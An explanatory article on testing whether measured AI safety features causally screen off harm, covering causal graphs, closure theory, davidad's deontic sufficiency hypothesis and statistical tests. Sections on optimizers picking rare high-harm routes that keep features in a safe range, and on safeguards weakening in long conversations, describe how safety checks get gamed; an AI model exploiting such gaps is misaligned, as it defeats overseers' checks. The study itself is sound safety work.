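# Testing whether a chosen set of safety features is causally closed

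## What it means for safety features to be causally closed

A list of measured safety features is causally closed with respect to a harmful event if setting those features to given values determines the probability of the event, so that changing anything else has no effect on it. The idea is relevant to how developers test AI systems, and the theory behind it comes from causal modelling, a field shared by statistics, computer science and philosophy that uses graphs to work out what would happen if someone changed one part of a system.

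A developer deciding whether to release an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for a user, might record three things for every test task: how dangerous the request is, which permissions the agent has, and how active the model is along one internal direction that researchers interpret as a sign of deception. If tasks with low values on all three almost never end in harm, the developer might clear the agent for such tasks.

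This conclusion is sound only if a task with those low values carries the same small risk after release as it did in testing. It does if the recorded features determine the chance of harm regardless of the user, the language, and how long the session has already run. If session length has its own effect on the chance of harm, longer sessions after release can make the conclusion false even when every recorded feature has the same value as in testing.

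The harm outcome Y is the harmful event whose probability is in question. The safety features S are the measured variables that the developer treats as all that matters for Y. The remaining variables W are everything else that could influence Y, recorded or not. W excludes effects of the harm itself, such as an incident report. It also excludes the steps by which S produces harm, such as the text of the model's reply, because these count as part of S's effect on Y. Lowercase letters stand for particular values of these variables.

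### Causal graphs and screening off

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. In an example from Pearl (2009), *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the season affects whether rain falls and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and the sprinkler both affect whether the pavement is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. There is no arrow from season to slipperiness, because the season affects slipperiness only through the other variables. Statisticians call a variable's direct causes its parents. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes. A more detailed graph might put a film of water between wetness and slipperiness.

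Two variables are independent when learning one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given a third when this holds once the third is known. Season and slipperiness are dependent, since some seasons are wetter than others, but someone who already knows whether the pavement is wet learns nothing more about slipperiness from the date. Wetness screens off season from slipperiness. In general, S screens off W from Y when, once S is known, W carries no further information about Y:

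P(y | s, w) = P(y | s)

The causal Markov condition connects the arrows to these probabilities. Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis (2026), in *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery*, give its usual short form: each variable is independent of its non-descendants (the variables it does not affect, directly or through others) given its parents. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, limits the condition to sets of variables with no hidden common causes. If the condition holds and the developer's list includes every direct cause of harm, then the list screens off harm from everything else except its effects.

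W leaves those effects out because of this exception. An incident report is strong evidence that harm occurred, whatever the request's danger rating. If W included incident reports, no list of causes could screen W off.

A list can also include the right quantity but measure it too coarsely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* describes a variable Z that is a common cause of X and Y. If a cruder variable that records only "high" or "low" replaces Z, X may still carry information about the exact value of Z, and so about Y. A two-level danger rating for requests has this weakness, because the wording of a request may show how high its danger is within the "high" level, and that difference may affect harm.

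A related term is the Markov blanket of a variable, the smallest set of other variables that makes it independent of all the rest. In a causal graph with no hidden common causes, it consists of the variable's parents (direct causes), its children (direct effects) and the children's other parents. For harm, the blanket would include the incident report and whatever else leads people to file reports. The blanket is useful for guessing whether harm has already happened, but a developer who wants to know what causes harm needs only the parents.

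### The safety factorization

The chain rule of probability allows anyone to write the joint distribution of the three groups of variables as

P(w, s, y) = P(w) P(s | w) P(y | s, w)

This holds for every system, safe or dangerous, so it carries no information about any of them. The safety factorization is the claim that w can go from the last factor:

P(w, s, y) = P(w) P(s | w) P(y | s)

As Pearl explains for networks in general, the deletion is the only empirical claim. The factor P(s | w) remains, so W may influence S to any degree. For example, some users may send far more dangerous requests than others. The claim is that such differences affect harm only through S.

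Dropping W greatly reduces the number of harm probabilities to estimate. If S is one yes-or-no feature and W consists of ten yes-or-no variables, the factorization cuts the number from 2^11, or 2,048, to two. A developer who quotes one harm rate for risky requests and another for the rest is relying on that reduction.

Still, the factorization describes frequencies in one population, which only partly determine the direction of the arrows. Averin and colleagues give three graphs on three variables: a chain, the same chain reversed, and a fork in which the middle variable causes the other two. In all three, the middle variable screens off the outer ones, so tests of independence can't distinguish the graphs. A developer's decision depends on more than these frequencies, because release changes the conditions under which the system runs.

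### Setting a variable and observing it

*Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) uses red wine and heart attacks to explain the difference between prediction and intervention. An insurer who wants to predict claims needs only the rate of heart attacks among people who drink a glass or two a day. The insurer doesn't need to know whether wine protects them or whether some social or economic factor leads to both moderate drinking and healthier habits. An epidemiologist who is considering paying people to drink wine needs the rate among people who drink because of the programme. If the social or economic factor explains the association, the observed rate gives the epidemiologist the wrong answer.

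Pearl writes the epidemiologist's number as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when someone intervenes from outside to set X to x. In the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into X and leaves the rest alone. Seeing the sprinkler on gives us evidence that the season is dry, but we learn nothing about the season by turning it on ourselves.

Causal closure is the claim about S and W in these terms:

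P(y | do(s), do(w)) = P(y | do(s)) for every s and every w

A set of safety features is causally closed if, whatever values we set them to, changing anything else leaves the probability of harm the same. In *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl call a condition of this form interventional invariance. They show that in a correct causal graph it holds for each variable once an intervention fixes that variable's parents. They describe the parents as a sort of causal Markov blanket. This blanket leaves out the variable's children because forcing an effect to take some value doesn't change its cause.

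Causal closure is a stronger claim than the safety factorization. Suppose long sessions make harm more likely, but an extra filter switches on in every long session and removes exactly the added risk. The records then contain short sessions without the filter and long sessions with it, and both have the same harm rate. Neither session length nor filter status helps predict harm once S is known, so the safety factorization holds. But if an engineer turns the filter off during a long session, the risk of harm rises even though S stays fixed, so S was never causally closed.

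Theorists call this kind of exact cancellation a failure of faithfulness, the assumption that every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a proof that in linear models the parameter values producing such failures have measure zero, so values drawn at random from a continuous range would almost never produce one. This is somewhat reassuring about systems nobody designed, but less so about a product in which engineers tune safeguards to cancel known risks. In either case, a near cancellation looks exact in a modest sample.

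Given the causal Markov condition, closure does imply screening off, so records in which W predicts harm at fixed S count against closure. However, W may not be the reason closure fails. Suppose a user's language and unrecorded intent both affect the danger rating, and intent also affects harm directly. Among requests with the same high rating, language is evidence about intent, because either could explain the rating. Language therefore predicts harm, although changing it at a fixed rating would not affect harm. Closure fails here because of intent. This effect is known as explaining away, and Bareinboim and colleagues prefer conditions stated wholly in terms of interventions partly because it does not arise in them.

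### Closure and causal sufficiency are different claims

Much of the theory of causal graphs assumes causal sufficiency, which means that no unmeasured variable is a common cause of two or more measured variables. Sufficiency neither implies causal closure nor follows from it, though the two are easy to confuse because both sound like "nothing important is missing".

A hidden variable that affects Y and no other measured variable doesn't violate sufficiency, because it is not a common cause of two measured variables. It does violate closure, because it changes the chance of harm while S stays fixed. The theory allows such variables by design. In the standard equations, each measured variable depends on its parents and on an error term that stands for all its unlisted causes, and the causal Markov condition follows as long as the error terms are independent of one another. A hidden cause that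 affects only harm is therefore included in the error term of Y. This doesn't matter when estimating the average effect of S in a fixed population, since the error term averages out. But that average can change when the system is moved to a different population, so the hidden cause may then be the largest risk.

A hidden common cause of two safety features can violate sufficiency without violating closure. Suppose the type of customer account, which nobody recorded, affects both how dangerous the requests are and which permissions the agent holds, and affects harm only through them. Sufficiency fails because two measured variables share an unmeasured cause. An analyst who assumed sufficiency would look for a causal link between requests and permissions where none exists. Closure still holds because account type makes no difference to harm once the request and the permissions are both fixed.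 This requires both features to be on the list. If permissions were left off, closure would fail because they would be a remaining variable with a direct effect on harm.

Both claims fail when there is a hidden confounder, a variable that affects a safety feature and also affects harm by a separate route.

### A running example: long sessions

An example with invented numbers shows how a hidden variable can mislead a developer even if it affects only harm. Let S = 1 mark a risky request and H = 1 a long session. The developer does not record session length. H is independent of S, so risky requests are as common in long sessions as in short ones. A risky request leads to harm 2% of the time in a short session and 10% of the time in a long one. Long sessions make up 5% of the tests and 50% of real use.

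The harm rate for risky requests is then an average over the two kinds of session:

In testing: 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 2.4%

In use: 0.50 × 2% + 0.50 × 10% = 6.0%

That is 24 harmful events per thousand risky requests in testing and 60 after release. Only the mix of sessions changed; the model is the same and the requests are no riskier.

The developer cannot detect the problem from the test log. It has only two columns, S and Y, and any two columns fit the formula P(s) P(y | s), so there is no independence to test. Assigning risky and safe requests at random would not help. Because H is independent of S, there is no confounding, and the experiment would return 2.4% again, the correct effect of a risky request in the test population. Even with a perfect experiment, the developer could still be wrong by a factor of two and a half about the world outside. The developer could detect the gap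 by comparing settings, because the same value of S would go with two different harm rates.

Using conversation length as the hidden variable has some basis in practice. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In its example, a model correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. The page gives no harm rates, so it supports the direction of the effect but not the 2% and 10% figures.

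OpenAI's later *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others, on internal tests built to be difficult. It also described a second way a list of features can fall short. A request that looks ordinary alone can mean something else after earlier signs of distress, sometimes in a separate conversation. A danger rating based only on the latest message leaves those signs in W. OpenAI's remedy was to have a model write short factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context and to supply them when a serious concern arises. This moves part of W into what the system takes into account.

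### Why one test can refute closure and no number can prove it

The equation for closure must hold for every s and every w, so it is false if the harm probabilities differ at even a single pair of values. In the running example, a tester could send 1,000 risky requests in short sessions and 1,000 in long ones, choosing the length at random. The expected counts are 20 harmful events in the short sessions and 100 in the long ones, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Bareinboim and colleagues similarly point out that controlled experiments can in principle test each assumption in a causal graph, and that if one fails, the graph is wrong and will mispredict some intervention.

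Before running the test, the tester must specify which actions count as changing W while holding S fixed. Otherwise, a developer who sees harm rise in long sessions can always reply that lengthening the session must have changed S too, and no result could count against the list. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) addresses this problem and shows how non-circular interpretations of interventions can make causal models falsifiable. For session length, the tester can define the danger rating in advance, apply it to the same request in short and long sessions, and check that the rating stays the same.

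To show that S passes, a tester must try every combination of the remaining variables at each setting of S. With 20 yes-or-no variables, that is 2^20, or about a million, combinations per setting. Bareinboim and colleagues call this kind of testing combinatorially explosive and propose varying one variable at a time while holding all the others constant. This takes fewer kinds of experiment, but their condition must hold at every setting of the variables held constant. A tester who works from a single baseline will miss pairs of changes that are dangerous only in combination.

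Small samples hide effects too. Suppose a developer does start recording session length, and a test run contains 100 risky requests, five of them in long sessions. If each of those five has a 10% chance of ending in harm, the chance that none does is 0.9^5, or about 59%. The test will therefore probably show no harm in long sessions, even though their true harm rate is five times that of short ones. Statisticians call this failure to detect a real dependence a type II error. Larger samples make it less likely, but only for variables that the developer records.

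Records from normal operation cannot replace the missing experiments either. Spirtes notes that a causal model generally cannot be validated on data from an unmanipulated population, because it contains predictions about a manipulated population that may not exist yet. The population in which half the sessions are long, for example, does not exist before release.

A developer may also require only approximate closure instead of the exact equation, so that changing W moves the harm probability by no more than a stated amount. This claim is more realistic and just as general, since the bound must hold for every w, including values of variables nobody has named. A tester who varied language, topic and the user's age across thousands of short sessions would find a steady 2% harm rate for risky requests.

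## When a summary of a system can stand in for the system

Safety features summarize a much more detailed situation. A danger rating of "low" covers thousands of differently worded requests, and the activity along one internal direction is a single number that summarizes a model's whole internal state. Whether the features are causally closed depends on what these summaries leave out. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of such summaries for systems that change over time. Its main example is software. A program that adds two numbers returns the same result whatever the individual electrons in the transistors are doing, so predicting or controlling the result doesn't require tracking the electrons.

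### Two machines for one summary

Let X be the detailed state of a system at each moment, and let Z = f(X) be a summary of that state. For an AI agent, X might contain the model's activations, the conversation so far and the contents of the user's computer. Z might contain the safety features and a flag that turns on when harm occurs. Z needs the flag because the theory is about how well a summary predicts its own future.

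The first step is to group histories of X that give the same probabilities for everything that can happen next. If an agent's possible futures have the same probabilities whether it reads a file before or after a web page, those two histories belong in the same group. Each group is a causal state, a term from computational mechanics, the field that studies how processes store and use information about their past. The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the process's ε-machine (epsilon-machine), the simplest model that predicts the process as well as its full history does.

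A summary has two machines of this kind. Its ε-machine groups histories of Z by the future of Z they predict, and its υ-machine (upsilon-machine) groups histories of X by the future of Z they predict. An analyst could build the ε-machine from the log of ratings and flags alone. Building the υ-machine requires access to every detail of X, although the machine keeps only the details that affect later ratings and flags.

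Rosas and colleagues call a summary causally closed when the states of the two machines match one to one. Every difference in the detail that matters for the summary's future then shows up in the summary itself. They call the summary informationally closed when

I(past of X; future of Z | past of Z) = 0

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero only if the two are independent. Informational closure is therefore a case of screening off. Once we know the summary's past, also knowing the detail doesn't reduce our uncertainty about the summary's future.

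The paper's first theorem proves that the two definitions are equivalent, even though the first compares the structure of two models and the second compares only amounts of information. The υ-machine keeps all the information that X holds about the future of Z, and the ε-machine keeps all that Z's own past holds, so the quantity above is the difference between how much information the two machines carry about Z's future. If the difference is zero, the ε-machine's states predict the summary as well as any grouping of detailed histories. The υ-machine is the coarsest grouping that predicts this well, so its states can only be mergers of the ε-machine's states. But the ε-machine is the coarsest grouping of Z's pasts that predicts this well, so none of its states can be merged, and the two sets of states match one to one. Conversely, if the machines match, they predict equally well and the difference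 is zero.

This seems to turn a causal question into one about prediction, which a developer could answer from logs. But Rosas and colleagues note that their closure supports conclusions about interventions only if X describes the system completely or, equivalently, if interventions don't change the conditional probabilities of X. If X is a partial record, closure means only that adding recorded details to the summary doesn't improve the prediction, which concerns cause only in the weaker sense known as Granger causality.

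Whether a summary is closed depends on what X includes. If X contains only request risk S and harm Y, as in the running example's two-column log, the summary (S, Y) is identical to X and closed by definition. If X also includes session length H, the summary is no longer closed, because a long session makes a risky request five times as likely to end in harm. A developer can in principle record every activation inside a model, but not what a user intends to do with the answer. A summary may therefore be closed relative to the model's internals and still omit a cause of harm.

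### Merging states that carry different risks

The theory becomes easy to check when X is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current one. A chain is lumpable if it remains memoryless after someone merges some of its states. In the smallest example that Rosas and colleagues give, there are three states, a, b and c, and the summary merges a and b. Closure then reduces to one condition:

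p(c | a) = p(c | b)

where p(c | a) is the chance of moving from a to c in one step. How often the system moves between a and b is irrelevant.

Let c be harm, and suppose a developer labels both a and b "safe". The agent might be editing files that have a backup in state a and files that have no backup in state b. If the chance of harm at the next step is 1% from a and 5% from b, the condition fails and the label is not closed. As with session length, the harm rate for "safe" then depends on the mix of cases. It is 1.4% if 10% of them are in b and 4.2% if 80% are. The developer can fix this by splitting the label in two or by adding whether a backup exists to the list of features.

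The past values of a label like this also help predict harm. Suppose half of all sessions start in each state and stay there until harm occurs. Sessions in b reach harm sooner, so a growing share of the surviving sessions are in a. After 50 steps without harm, about 89% of them are in a, and the risk at the next step has fallen from 3% to about 1.5%. The label was "safe" the whole time, yet someone who knows how long it has been "safe" can predict harm better than someone who sees only its current value. Rosas and colleagues construct a three-state chain with the same property, in which the merged label needs an unlimited number of causal states because each further step changes the prediction.

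A log without such a memory is weaker evidence, because some merged chains are memoryless only from particular starting conditions, a property mathematicians call weak lumpability. Only strong lumpability, which depends on the transition probabilities alone, guarantees closure. A label may therefore look self-contained under the mix of cases in one test suite but not under another mix.

Some summaries pass the test for closure. In the Ehrenfest model of a gas, n molecules occupy two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, the chance that the count there falls by one is qz/n, whichever molecules they are, so the count is closed. Anyone who wants to control the future count can set the current count and ignore the individual molecules.

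### When setting a feature has no single meaning

Every way of following the instruction "Put 30 molecules in the left chamber" has the same consequences for the count, so the instruction is complete for this purpose. "Put the agent in a safe state" is incomplete because it doesn't specify which safe state, and the risk is 1% in state a but 5% in state b.

Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, study this problem using total cholesterol, which they treat as the sum of LDL and HDL. In their example, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it. If a patient has 130 units of LDL and 50 of HDL, a doctor could bring the total from 180 to 200 by adding 20 units of LDL, which would raise the risk, or 20 units of HDL, which would lower it. The effect of setting total cholesterol to 200 is therefore undefined until someone specifies how to do it.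 Survey data will still give a heart disease rate for people whose total is 200, but that rate reflects the mix of LDL and HDL common among them. It is useful for predicting disease in that population but may mislead a doctor choosing a treatment.

The effect of changing a danger rating can also depend on how it is changed. A user can lower a request's rating from 8 to 2 by removing the dangerous part, or by asking for the same thing in euphemisms. If the two methods lead to different harm rates, then P(y | do(s)), the probability of harm y when the rating is set to s, has no definite value.

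When S is computed from the detailed state, changing W while S stays fixed means moving among detailed states that give S the same value. S is closed only if all of these states lead to harm with the same probability.

### Small leaks on average

Few summaries of a real AI system would pass an exact test. A natural relaxation is to limit how much the remaining variables add to a prediction of harm:

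I(Y; W | S) ≤ ε

The left side is the mutual information between Y and W given S, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero exactly when S screens off W from Y.

To see what the limit guarantees, write D(s, w) for the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P(y | s, w) from P(y | s), a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The mutual information is the average of D(s, w) over the population. The total variation distance between the same two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. For a yes-or-no harm it is simply the gap between the two harm rates. Pinsker's inequality bounds it for each pair of values:

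TV(s, w) ≤ sqrt(D(s, w) / 2)

Now average both sides. Because the square root is a concave function, the average of the roots is at most the root of the average, so

average TV ≤ sqrt(I(Y; W | S) / 2) ≤ sqrt(ε / 2)

In the running example, risky requests have a harm rate of 2.4% in testing, made up of 2% in short sessions and 10% in long ones. The divergence from the overall rate is about 0.00036 nats for short sessions and 0.0698 for long ones. Long sessions are 5% of the tests, so the information that H adds given S = 1 is

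0.95 × 0.00036 + 0.05 × 0.0698 ≈ 0.0038 nats

This is only about 3% of the total uncertainty about harm for such requests. The bound allows an average gap of 4.4 percentage points, and the true average gap is 0.76 points. Yet harm rises from 2.4% in testing to 6% in use, and it would reach 10% in a deployment with only long sessions. Both increases are compatible with the bound because it averages over the mix of sessions in testing, which differs from the mix in use.

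The problem is worse for rare conditions. Suppose that instead of session length, the relevant condition occurs in one out of a thousand risky test requests and makes harm certain, while the harm rate is 2% otherwise. It adds about 0.0039 nats of information, almost the same as session length. A developer who saw only the leakage figure could not tell a moderate risk in one session out of twenty from certain harm in one request out of a thousand.

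If a value w makes up a share q of the cases at a given s, and the leakage at that s is ε, then D(s, w) can be as large as ε/q, and the guaranteed limit on the gap is sqrt(ε/2q). That limit is about 20 percentage points for long sessions in testing. For the condition that occurs once in a thousand requests, the formula gives a number above 1, so it sets no limit. Averaging the leakage over S makes it even less informative. If one test request in ten is risky and session length makes no difference to the others, I(Y; W | S) falls to about 0.0004 nats, although the danger in long sessions is unchanged.

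### A ceiling on harm

A developer may not need to know the exact harm rate. It may be enough that harm stays below some acceptable level δ whenever the features are in a safe range:

P(harm | do(s), do(w)) ≤ δ for every s in the safe range and every w

This claim is weaker than causal closure in that it lets W affect harm as long as the probability of harm never exceeds δ, and it doesn't restrict what happens outside the safe range. But it also sets an upper limit on the probability of harm, which closure does not. A feature set could be causally closed even if the harm rate were 50% at every value.

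In the earlier examples, the label "safe" that covers states a and b is not closed, but it satisfies the one-sided claim with δ = 0.05. Risky requests satisfy it with δ = 0.10 if session length is the only other influence. A developer who had reported this ceiling instead of the 2.4% average would have been right both in testing and in use, because if every session's rate is at most δ, the average over any mix of sessions is too.

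The upper bound is pessimistic because one bad value of w sets it for all the others. Evidence for it is also as hard to collect as evidence for closure, since both claims cover every w.

### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, published by David Dalrymple (davidad) in December 2022, sets out a plan that includes a claim of this form. Under the plan, experts and AI assistants build a formal model of the world, and people state in the model's language which outcomes an AI must avoid. Software then searches for a way for the AI to act and proves a bound on the chance that it causes those outcomes. The model is a set of probability distributions, and the proof has to hold for the worst of them.

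The plan works only if people can write down a list of conditions sufficient for safety. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions) is that they can. Under this hypothesis, there is a "human-understandable set of features of finite trajectories" (courses of events in the model), each scored on a scale with a maximum of 0. If every score is close to 0, people can be fairly sure of a "high probability of existential safety" (roughly, of humanity's survival). The hypothesis also includes the claim that holding the features at 0 is feasible with technology within the reach of science, which rules out a list too strict to satisfy.

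In the notation used here, S is the set of trajectory features, the safe range is the region near 0, Y is an existential catastrophe, and δ is the small probability that remains. Unlike the developer's list of ratings and permissions, trajectory features can refer to what happens to people, because a trajectory includes consequences. This makes sufficiency easier to achieve. But someone has to predict those consequences before the system acts, so the safety claim also depends on the quality of the world-model.

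*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports davidad's example of a listener who knows nothing about music but can still be confident that their hearing is safe if the sound level stays below 80 decibels. Melody, genre and instrument belong to W, and none of them damages the ear below that threshold. The sound level is not closed over its whole range, since at 110 decibels the harm also depends heavily on the length of the concert, but the one-sided safety claim only concerns levels below 80.

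The main reason davidad gives for optimism is work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on a formal notion of boundaries. He finds it plausible that some natural property Q lies in the wide gap between everything that people value and the bare requirement that an AI not kill everyone. Q would be strong enough to imply survival and much simpler than a full account of human values. As Kolly and Segerie describe it, most of the conditions would forbid an AI to cross a Markov blanket, here the set of variables that separates a person or group from their surroundings. These conditions would cover violence and pandemics, but they would probably not allow the AI to cure cancer, which develops inside the blanket.

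Law is another precedent for davidad, because increasingly formal rules about what is definitely bad seem to have done much to reduce bad outcomes. davidad's *A list of core AI safety problems* (2023) also argues that specifying the absence of a catastrophe would buy time to work on the harder problem of specifying what is good. If one of the plan's hypotheses were false, davidad expected people to discover this before deployment, so the attempt would fail without doing great damage.

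The decibel example may make the hypothesis look easier to satisfy than it is. Loud sound damages hearing in a way that researchers understand and can measure with one instrument. An existential catastrophe could come from weapons, disease, the loss of political control or something nobody has listed, and the features have to cover all of them. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* makes this objection, arguing that no finite set of rules would ensure existential safety and that an AI that followed such rules could still lead humanity into a dystopia.

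Duration is a separate limit. According to Kolly and Segerie, davidad was optimistic about conditions that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. Kolly and Segerie consider it risky to rely on a partial list for decades while a powerful system acts on the world. Davidad also once shared the older complaint that a proof about a model proves nothing about the world, but by 2022 thought that good enough models were plausible, provided they represented uncertainty by sets of distributions.

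### What an optimizer does with the remaining freedom

A commenter on davidad's post noted that anything able to find a policy that satisfies the theorem "is putting adversarial pressure on your theorem". This pressure affects every feature set, because a system that searches for good plans while keeping S in the safe range also chooses w, and may choose values that almost never occur in ordinary use.

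Suppose there are 1,000 ways to complete a task, all with the same acceptable ratings. In 999 of them the chance of harm is 0.1%, and in the last one it is 50%. If we test ways picked at random, the average harm rate is about 0.15%. The leakage in the test data is about 0.0027 nats, less than the leakage from session length in the running example. But if the dangerous way is also the fastest, an agent that searches for speed will pick it every time, even if it has no wish to cause harm. The harm rate is then 50%, more than 300 times the tested figure.

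The protection a feature set gives against this search depends on which claim is true of it. If S is causally closed, the search cannot affect harm at all, since every w has the same risk at a given s. If the one-sided claim holds, the search can raise harm to at most δ. A small average leakage gives no protection, because the optimizer replaces the distribution over which the average was taken. Training against a feature can create the same pressure inside a model by rewarding harmful routes that the feature misses.

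The plan includes defences against this. Some of the AI services in davidad's design look for courses of events that satisfy every stated condition but that people would strongly disapprove of, which is a direct search for a w that refutes sufficiency. The worst-case reading of the world-model has a similar purpose, since a harmful scheme should fail the proof if any distribution in the set exposes it. Both defences cover only what the model can represent, so an optimizer could still exploit a real mechanism that the model leaves out, and the proof would remain valid for the model.

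### Where the programme stands

In March 2024, davidad added a note calling the original text largely outdated and referring readers to Safeguarded AI, a research programme that davidad went on to direct at ARIA, the United Kingdom's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Hardly any new evidence for the hypothesis has appeared. A co-author of the 2023 explanation later reviewed the post and named the lack of any prototype, even in a simple video game, as the main worry about the plan.

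The programme has since cancelled a planned phase of machine learning research. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. Nora Ammann took over as director in spring 2026, as ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) announced, and davidad became an adviser. The published dialogue *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions* reports that davidad now thinks it unlikely that language models scaled up to superintelligence would kill everyone.

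In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann set out an updated programme thesis that moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann judges that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified safeguards has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. The method still uses one-sided claims. A typical specification puts an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome, compared with what would happen if the system did nothing.

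Claims of this type have a better record when the harm is narrow. Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. A computer intrusion is much easier to specify than an existential catastrophe, so this success only slightly supports the original hypothesis. Ammann also expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to check. The programme plans to add monitors that compare incoming observations with the model while a system runs, and is due to end in late 2027.

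## Testing recorded data for other predictors of harm

The easiest way to try to refute a list of safety features is to check it against records the developer already has. If the user's language, the length of the session or any other column in the log still helps predict harm among requests with the same S, that is evidence against closure. These tests cover only recorded variables.

### Comparing requests with the same features

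When S takes only a few values, the developer can group the requests by S and compare harm rates within each group. Comparing rates over the whole log would be misleading. If long sessions contain more risky requests, they will end in harm more often even if session length has no effect of its own.

Suppose the log in the running example holds 2,000 risky requests, 100 of them in long sessions. At the assumed rates, 10 of the 100 requests in long sessions end in harm, as do 38 of the 1,900 in short ones. The developer can use a permutation test to check whether chance could explain the difference. The developer shuffles the labels "long" and "short" among the 2,000 requests many times and counts how many of the 48 harmful requests are labeled "long" each time. If session length is irrelevant once S is known, every shuffle is as likely as the real arrangement. The average count is 2.4, and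 a count of ten or more occurs only about once in ten thousand shuffles, so the developer can reject the claim that S screens off session length.

The developer then does the same for every other value of S and combines the results. This method keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level, usually 5%, for any sample size, but it needs several requests in each group. Three features with ten levels each make 1,000 groups, so a log of 2,000 requests has two per group on average, and a group with only one request allows no comparison. Merging levels makes the groups larger, but W may then predict harm only because it carries information that the merging removed.

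### Regression residuals for continuous features

The activity along an internal direction is a continuous number, so almost every request has its own value of S. The developer has to compare requests with similar values instead. Shah and Peters (2019), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, propose doing this with two regressions, one that predicts W from S and one that predicts Y from S. Any regression method will do. For each request i, the analyst multiplies the two prediction errors, or residuals:

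R_i = (w_i − predicted w_i) × (y_i − predicted y_i)

If sessions that are longer than S predicts also end in harm more often than S predicts, these products are positive on average. The generalised covariance measure (GCM) divides their average by its standard error:

T = √n × mean(R) / sd(R)

If S screens off W from Y and the regressions are accurate enough, T approximately follows a standard normal distribution, so it falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

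The 2,000 risky requests all have the same S, so the predictions are the averages, 5% for a long session and 2.4% for harm. The mean of the products is 0.0038 and their standard deviation is about 0.066, so T is about 2.6. A T this large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred logs. This is weaker evidence than the permutation test gave, because the ten harmful long sessions that raise the mean also produce most of the variance.

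"Accurate enough" means that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This holds if each mean squared error shrinks faster than 1/√n, which many methods achieve when the underlying relationship is smooth. The condition is on the product because the main bias in T comes from multiplying one regression's error by the other's. A poor prediction of session length therefore adds little bias if the prediction of harm is good.

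Shah and Peters show that testing the residuals for any kind of dependence can raise a false alarm. In their example, S controls how widely both W and Y vary, so large residuals in one tend to accompany large residuals in the other, although W carries no information about Y once S is known. The GCM does not raise a false alarm here because the average product of the residuals is still zero.

A log may have a hundred other columns, and at a 5% false-alarm rate, a hundred irrelevant columns would produce about five alarms. Shah and Peters therefore take the largest absolute value of T over all columns and compare it with the largest value in simulated normal data with the same correlations. The developer can also add transformed columns, such as the square of session length, to detect harm that is common in both very short and very long sessions, but must choose the transformations before looking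 at the data.

The GCM can detect a dependence only if the average product differs from zero. If long sessions raise the chance of harm at high values of S and lower it equally at low values, the two effects may cancel. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) constructs a case in which the dependence rises and falls like a sine wave as the conditioning variable changes, and the GCM cannot detect it at any sample size.

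Kernel tests can. A kernel is a function k that measures how similar two values are. In its simplest form, the kernel-based conditional independence test averages

k(s_i, s_j) × R_i × R_j

over all pairs of different requests. If k equals 1 for every pair, the result is roughly the square of the mean product, and He and colleagues show that the GCM is nearly a special case of the kernel test. If k is large only for similar values of S, then effects at high and low values no longer cancel. The analyst has to choose how quickly k falls off. If k is too wide, it blurs the effects together, and if it is too narrow, it leaves too few pairs to estimate them.

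### Why no test works for every continuous distribution

Shah and Peters also prove that every such test needs an assumption about the data. Suppose a test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below α for every continuous distribution in which S screens off W from Y. Then its chance of detecting a real dependence is also at most α, for every continuous alternative and every sample size. With α at 5%, the test would detect a real dependence no more often than an alarm raised at random 5% of the time.

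The proof encodes W in the danger rating S. Suppose that W affects harm at a fixed danger rating, and that ratings have unlimited decimal places. The proof replaces the digits of each rating from the thirtieth decimal place onward with digits that encode W. The altered data are practically indistinguishable from the original, but harm is now independent of W given S. A test that often rejects independence on the original data will reject it about as often on the altered data, where every rejection is a false alarm. If the false alarm rate may not exceed 5%, the rate of correct detections on the original data can't exceed 5% either.

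This argument requires only S to be continuous, so it applies even though harm is a yes-or-no variable. W can be a label for the source of each request, so the theorem also limits tests of whether the relationship between harm and S is the same in two settings. *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman, 2020) gives a second proof, which shows that arbitrarily small shifts of the data points can turn any continuous distribution with bounded values into a conditionally independent one.

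The theorem means that a developer who reports a valid test with continuous features has assumed something about how harm and the other variables change with S, and the report should state that assumption. The assumption is needed even to rule out implausible cases, such as a danger rating that encodes a user's session length in its thirtieth decimal place.

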